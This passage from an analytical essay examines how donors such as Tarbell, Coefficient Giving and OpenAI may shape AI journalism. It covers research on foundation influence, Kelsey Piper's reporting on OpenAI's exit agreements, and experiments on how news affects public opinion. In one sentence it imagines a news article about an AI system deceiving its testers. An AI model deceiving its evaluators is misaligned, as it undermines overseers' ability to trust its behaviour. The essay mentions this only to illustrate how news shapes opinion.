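The centre's nine fellows, who receive up to $25,000 each, will investigate data centres and other infrastructure, governments' use of AI models, and surveillance. Each must also write a plan for getting the findings to people who can act on them. The centre's donors include Omidyar Network and Humanity AI, a coalition of funders that wants AI "shaped by and for people", according to the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. As at Tarbell, a firewall still leaves open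 which people and subjects the centre chooses, though its donors have different concerns from Tarbell's.

### What research on foundation-funded news can show

Scholars have studied foundations' influence on journalism for years, mostly by talking to the people involved. *Examining the Journalism Philanthropy Model* (Lincoln, 2025) reviewed this work and found conflicting results. Some studies describe foundations that seemingly pressed newsrooms to cover or avoid certain stories, or to report them in a particular way. Myers found that journalists had considerable freedom and could push back. Dutch foundation staff told van 't Hof and Deuze that they knew how powerful they were and tried not to interfere. Ha's interviews in the United States suggested that most funders and recipients respect editorial independence but define it differently.

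These results could all be true of different foundations. A journalist's admission of giving way is good evidence that such pressure exists, because it is embarrassing. A denial is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because funders and journalists have reputations to protect, and people who censor themselves may not notice. Interviews cannot show how common the pressure is or whether it changes what gets published.

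The research also suggests that newsrooms may adapt to donors before receiving any instructions. Nelson and Dahmen argued that publishers increasingly try editorial experiments because they know funders want them. Bunce found that journalists funded by the Gates Foundation worried that audiences would think them unable to report on the foundation. The foundation also funded organisations working on the subjects those journalists covered. Coefficient Giving similarly funds both AI safety work and reporting on AI.

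Advertisers have long created comparable pressures, but Konieczna says an advertiser mainly wants to sell products, while a foundation pays for journalism because it wants to affect society. But American adults in Ha's survey considered foundation-funded news considerably more trustworthy than news funded by advertising. This result counts somewhat against Tani's worry about trust, although people might answer differently about a donor with a known position on the subject.

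Lincoln found few studies of how philanthropic money affects the content of news, which is what the dispute over Tarbell is about. Most of the research is instead about how people in journalism experience donors' money.

### The AI industry's own money

OpenAI spends heavily on the media too. In April 2026 it bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, for a reported "low hundreds of millions" of dollars (Semafor, *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem*, 2026). Even $100 million would be almost four times Tarbell's total recorded income. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the agreement includes a commitment to editorial independence, and that the show would be more effective the more it was understood to be independent. He may well be right, but he is also defending independence as a means of persuasion.

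OpenAI's grants to newsrooms work differently. The Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local news, started a $10 million programme with OpenAI and Microsoft in October 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program* (2024). OpenAI later added another $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026). The programme has placed AI engineers in 11 news organisations, where they have built tools such as a chatbot that searches the Philadelphia Inquirer's archives. OpenAI also gave $5 million in 2023 to the American Journalism Project, which funds local nonprofit newsrooms, and has since promised it another $5 million and $3 million in credits, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. Axios disclosed in the article that OpenAI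 helps fund Axios' local newsletters.

The routes by which donors might influence AI reporters apply here as well:

| Possible influence | Newsroom grants | TBPN |
|---|---|---|
| Giving instructions | No known case; the money pays mainly for engineers and tools | The agreement promises independence, but OpenAI owns the show |
| Choosing people | Newsrooms hire engineers, not AI reporters | OpenAI bought a show whose style and audience it already knew |
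| Choosing subjects | Encourages newsrooms to use AI, but doesn't pay them to investigate it | Helps one technology show reach more people |
| Self-censorship | Possible wherever a newsroom needs the money or credits | Likely to be strongest when the hosts discuss OpenAI or its rivals |

Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, has warned newsrooms that OpenAI's giving is not altruistic and could stop at any time. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, estimates that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over a few years, more than any other company. He trusts editors to resist funders, but thinks that larger gifts make self-censorship more tempting. He wants newsrooms to name OpenAI even when the money comes through an intermediary, and to spend more on scrutinising AI companies as they accept more from them. (The Lenfest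 Institute and the American Journalism Project have both been his consulting clients.)

OpenAI's cash grants are close in size to Tarbell's recorded income of about $26 million. Tarbell's money adds reporters who cover AI, so it can affect that coverage directly, while OpenAI's grants are more likely to affect it indirectly, by making newsrooms dependent on a company they need to investigate.

### How to find out

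Lincoln suggests comparing how foundation-funded and commercial newsrooms cover the same topics, and following newsrooms over time to see whether funding changes their coverage. Tarbell's fellowship suits both methods unusually well because its fellows work alongside other reporters under the same editors.

Researchers could collect every AI story from several host newsrooms, remove the bylines and disclosures, and ask people who don't know which reporters Tarbell paid to record each story's subject, sources and tone. Specialists could check the stories for errors. Four comparisons would then help to separate the possible influences:

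- **Fellows and colleagues on the same events.** A consistent difference would show that they treat the same facts differently. NBC's and Puck's articles on the subpoenas would make a useful pair from separate newsrooms.
- **The same reporters before, during and after their placements.** A change that lasted only while Tarbell paid them would suggest instructions or self-censorship. If their tone never changed, Tarbell had probably picked people who already wrote that way. Senior fellows have enough earlier work for this test.
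- **Each newsroom before and after its first fellow, compared with similar newsrooms that never had one.** This would show whether the money changed the mix of subjects.
- **Coverage of Coefficient Giving, Anthropic and other organisations connected to the donors.** If fellows criticised them less often than their colleagues did, self-censorship would be a reasonable suspicion.

One class of fellows would probably be too small to reliably detect a moderate slant. Suppose 16 fellows each publish one story a week for 39 weeks, for a total of 624, and the researchers collect as many from a similar group of colleagues. One reporter's stories tend to resemble each other. If a tenth of the variation in tone lies between reporters, each group's 624 stories provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 12 percentage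 points. Several years of stories would narrow it.

Checking fellows' stories for errors matters as much as measuring their tone, because fellows could be gloomier about AI than their colleagues and also more accurate.

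## What stories changed, and what experiments show about news

Accurate, independent reporting reduces catastrophic risk only if somebody acts on it. A few stories seem to have led people to act. To judge them, it helps to know what the reporter published, what changed and when, whether the people who made the change cited the story, and whether they would have made it anyway. The last question is the hardest to answer, partly because the people who know most about it often have a reason not to be candid.

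### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, joint leaders of its team for controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned the same week. Most former staff would not discuss the company, and that Friday *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) explained why. Piper had seen an exit agreement that barred departing employees from ever criticising OpenAI, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars.

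OpenAI's position then changed quickly:

- **After publication,** a spokesperson said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a new policy.
- **On 18 May,** the chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the provision existed, said he had not known about it and apologised. According to Euronews (2024), he also invited former employees to contact him.
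- **On 22 May,** Vox published Piper's second story, with documents. OpenAI said that day that it would drop the non-disparagement clauses and release former employees from them, unless the promise not to criticise was mutual.
- **On 23 May,** OpenAI wrote to former employees to confirm this, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

The documents made Altman's apology harder to accept. In April 2023 he had signed papers that gave OpenAI almost unlimited power to take back former employees' equity. The company had given at least two people seven days to sign their exit agreements. When one former employee hired a lawyer, OpenAI warned him that he might be shut out of future tender offers, the organised sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares.

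Members of Congress cited the reporting. In a U.S. Senate letter (2024), five senators cited the second Vox story in a footnote and asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce the agreements. They also asked about tender offers, which Piper had listed as unresolved. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) quoted her first story in their own letter. By then OpenAI had told the five senators that it had voided the clauses for all current and former employees. Congress also had sources besides the press. Senator Grassley (2024) began his letter with a complaint that whistleblowers had made to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

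OpenAI would probably have softened the clause eventually anyway. Zee News' *OpenAI Never Clawed Back Any Employee's Vested Equity* reports Altman's claim that staff had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said much the same in a leaked message. Both had an obvious interest in saying so. But correcting a form for future leavers is a much smaller step than releasing everyone who had already signed, and Altman's first apology did not include that release, which seems to owe much more to the reporting.

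The most important readers were probably OpenAI's own employees. A story like this doesn't need a huge audience if it reaches people the company needs to keep. Equity often made up most of the employees' expected pay, and Piper's sources said her first story caused a firestorm inside the company. Executives had to answer questions about the contract at a staff meeting that Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

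Another reporter might have found the agreement, since former employee Daniel Kokotajlo had said publicly that he gave up his equity rather than sign. But Piper had interviewed OpenAI's founders as early as 2019, and she knew at once that threatening vested equity broke a rule many technology workers consider almost sacred. This is decent evidence that a specialist reporter can make a difference.

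The change's effect on safety is less clear. Former staff could now criticise OpenAI without risking their savings, and in June a group of current and former employees published an open letter about the company's conduct. Some of them might well have spoken out anyway, as Kokotajlo had.

Any later change in OpenAI's use of subpoenas would be harder to credit to a Tarbell fellow's 2025 NBC News article, because the subpoenas were already public knowledge.

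### Masks and Iraqi weapons

Two older cases in 80,000 Hours' review of journalism show how much good or harm a single article might do. In March 2020, Zeynep Tufekci argued in the New York Times for wearing masks against COVID-19, while public health experts were advising the opposite. In April, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended masks for everyone over the age of two. Michael Basso, a senior scientist there, later told the Times that Tufekci's public criticism had been the "tipping point".

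An insider's account is strong evidence, but Basso had been pushing for masks, and the decision was not his alone. A tipping point also implies that pressure was already building. 80,000 Hours wonders whether Tufekci sped up the change by only a few days or weeks. Even that could matter a great deal early in an epidemic, when infections multiply quickly.

In 2002, the New York Times reported that Saddam Hussein was intensifying his efforts to get parts for an atomic bomb. The article relied heavily on anonymous sources in the Bush administration, and its claims turned out to be dubious. Historian Daniel Strieff noted that many outlets spread the same idea, but that this article played an outsized part in the case for war. The administration might have gone to war anyway, but if the article made an invasion even slightly more likely, its expected harm was enormous, perhaps more than most reporters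 could offset in a career.

The Iraq article also shows why a citation can mislead, because any official who quoted it in support of the war was partly repeating the administration's own claims. AI reporters face a similar risk when they rely on unnamed sources in companies or government who want the public to believe something. Piper reduced this risk by publishing the key documents for readers to check.

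Sometimes a decision-maker attributes a decision to press coverage, but little changes as a result. Scott Pruitt resigned as head of the US Environmental Protection Agency after reports about his use of public funds, and he blamed "unrelenting attacks" for his departure. His successor had similar views.

### Randomising the news

All these cases are known because something happened afterwards, and few people study the stories that changed nothing. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose the stories before anyone knows what will follow.

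King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, managed to do this with real newsrooms. Each experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, jobs or climate. AI was not among them.
2. Two to five outlets, most of them small, agreed on a subject within that area and prepared articles about it.
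3. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and chose at random which week the articles would run.
4. They compared the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area in the two weeks.

The researchers ran the experiment 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016. Posts rose by about 19% on the first day. Over the week the articles caused about 13,200 extra posts, equal to 63% of an average day's total, before the effect faded around the sixth day. Each experiment added roughly three articles, so each article averaged about 4,500 extra posts. The number of people posting also rose, so the increase didn't come only from a few enthusiasts posting repeatedly. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

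This is good evidence of agenda-setting, the effect of news on which subjects people think and talk about. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' point of view, but that may be because people who already agreed posted more, not because anyone changed their mind.

The result is encouraging for small publications such as Transformer, but it came from several outlets publishing together, usually in quiet weeks. A single newsletter competing with a major product launch would probably have less effect. King and colleagues also didn't measure whether officials responded to the extra discussion.

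### What readers learn

*Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) tested how news affects readers' knowledge and opinions. The researchers worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, and recruited about 15,200 of its visitors for four experiments. Participants browsed a copy of the home page that included either a true item or a false version of it. In the experiment on crime, for example, some read that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and others that it had risen.

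After seeing a few sentences in the news section, 68.5% of those shown the true item correctly answered that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those shown the false one. The items had almost no effect on political attitudes or policy preferences. The experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap had similar results.

The 33 points probably overstate what an ordinary accurate story teaches, because the comparison group had read something false. The policy questions were also only loosely related to the news. After reading about the crime rate, participants had to say whether the authorities should be allowed to use facial recognition in public places, which a fall in crime doesn't obviously settle. Participants also saw the items only once and answered immediately. The experiments are therefore weak evidence against the slow effect Piper hopes for, in which years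 of coverage make a subject familiar.

They do suggest that a reporter shouldn't expect that one accurate article about, say, an AI system deceiving its testers will create support for regulation. Readers may learn the fact without changing their views on policy.

The effect did not require a reputable outlet. The gap in the crime experiment was still 24 points when the same items appeared as sponsored content from an invented outlet. *Influence of unknown media on public opinion* similarly found that unfamiliar outlets can sway their readers about as much as established ones do, but that people tend to avoid them. A new publication on AI may therefore have more trouble attracting readers than influencing them, which is a reason to place reporters in newsrooms that already have an audience.

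### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The Pulitzer Center and others complain that stories about extinction distract people from the damage AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in New York Times style so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

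The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. If such headlines distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Mostly they didn't:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
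| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values are adjusted for the large number of tests, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of a real effect. Only the first row, an increase in concern about immediate harms, is below that threshold. The only decrease narrowly misses it and did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

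This is fairly strong evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers less worried about present harms. But people can give every harm a high rating, whereas a parliamentary committee or a front page has room for only a few subjects. Critics could therefore accept all the results in the table and still fear that extinction will crowd out other harms there.

Raising concern also doesn't necessarily lead people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers, some of whom work for advocacy groups, think people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger they have never experienced. They also found that Google searches for "AI regulation"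 stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots.

A reporter who wants the public to demand action might therefore do better to write about children than about extinction. But people moved by those stories may ask for rules on children's use of chatbots, which could do nothing to reduce the danger of losing control over AI. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about children to build demand for broader measures, though their message test could not show whether it does.

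### Public opinion

Polls show that many Americans are uneasy about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of US adults thought development was too fast and 8% thought it was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

People can sincerely tell pollsters that AI might threaten humanity and still give other issues priority, for example by voting on the cost of housing. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

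Reporters can't be credited with all of the public's concern, because other events may also have contributed to it. In the week of Piper's first story, the public could also learn about a talking chatbot and the resignations of two prominent safety researchers. A poll taken at the end of that month could not have separated the effects of these events from those of the story. Resignations, incidents and new models also generate coverage, so concern and the number of stories could rise together even if the stories persuaded nobody. Most people hear about a resignation through the news, but many outlets would report it whether or not a donor had paid for an extra AI reporter.

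Surveying the same people before and after an event gives only limited evidence about what changes public opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, which asked for their views on existential risk from AI before and after the talk. So little time passed between the two sets of questions that the talk is the most likely cause of any change in answers. But people who choose to attend such a talk differ from the general public, and a survey taken right after it cannot show whether a change lasts.

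Over longer periods, many more explanations are possible. Swiss researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and found that acceptance of AI had fallen and demand for human control had grown. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) suggests that news about chatbots' errors and biases probably played a major part, but the researchers did not test this. People had also begun using the chatbots and could see the errors themselves.

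The size of the change differed between Switzerland's language regions, which have different news media but got the same chatbots. The researchers think differences in coverage may explain part of this. Measuring what each region's media published between the two surveys would help test that, but even a close match between coverage and the size of the change would not prove it, because the regions also differ in politics and culture.
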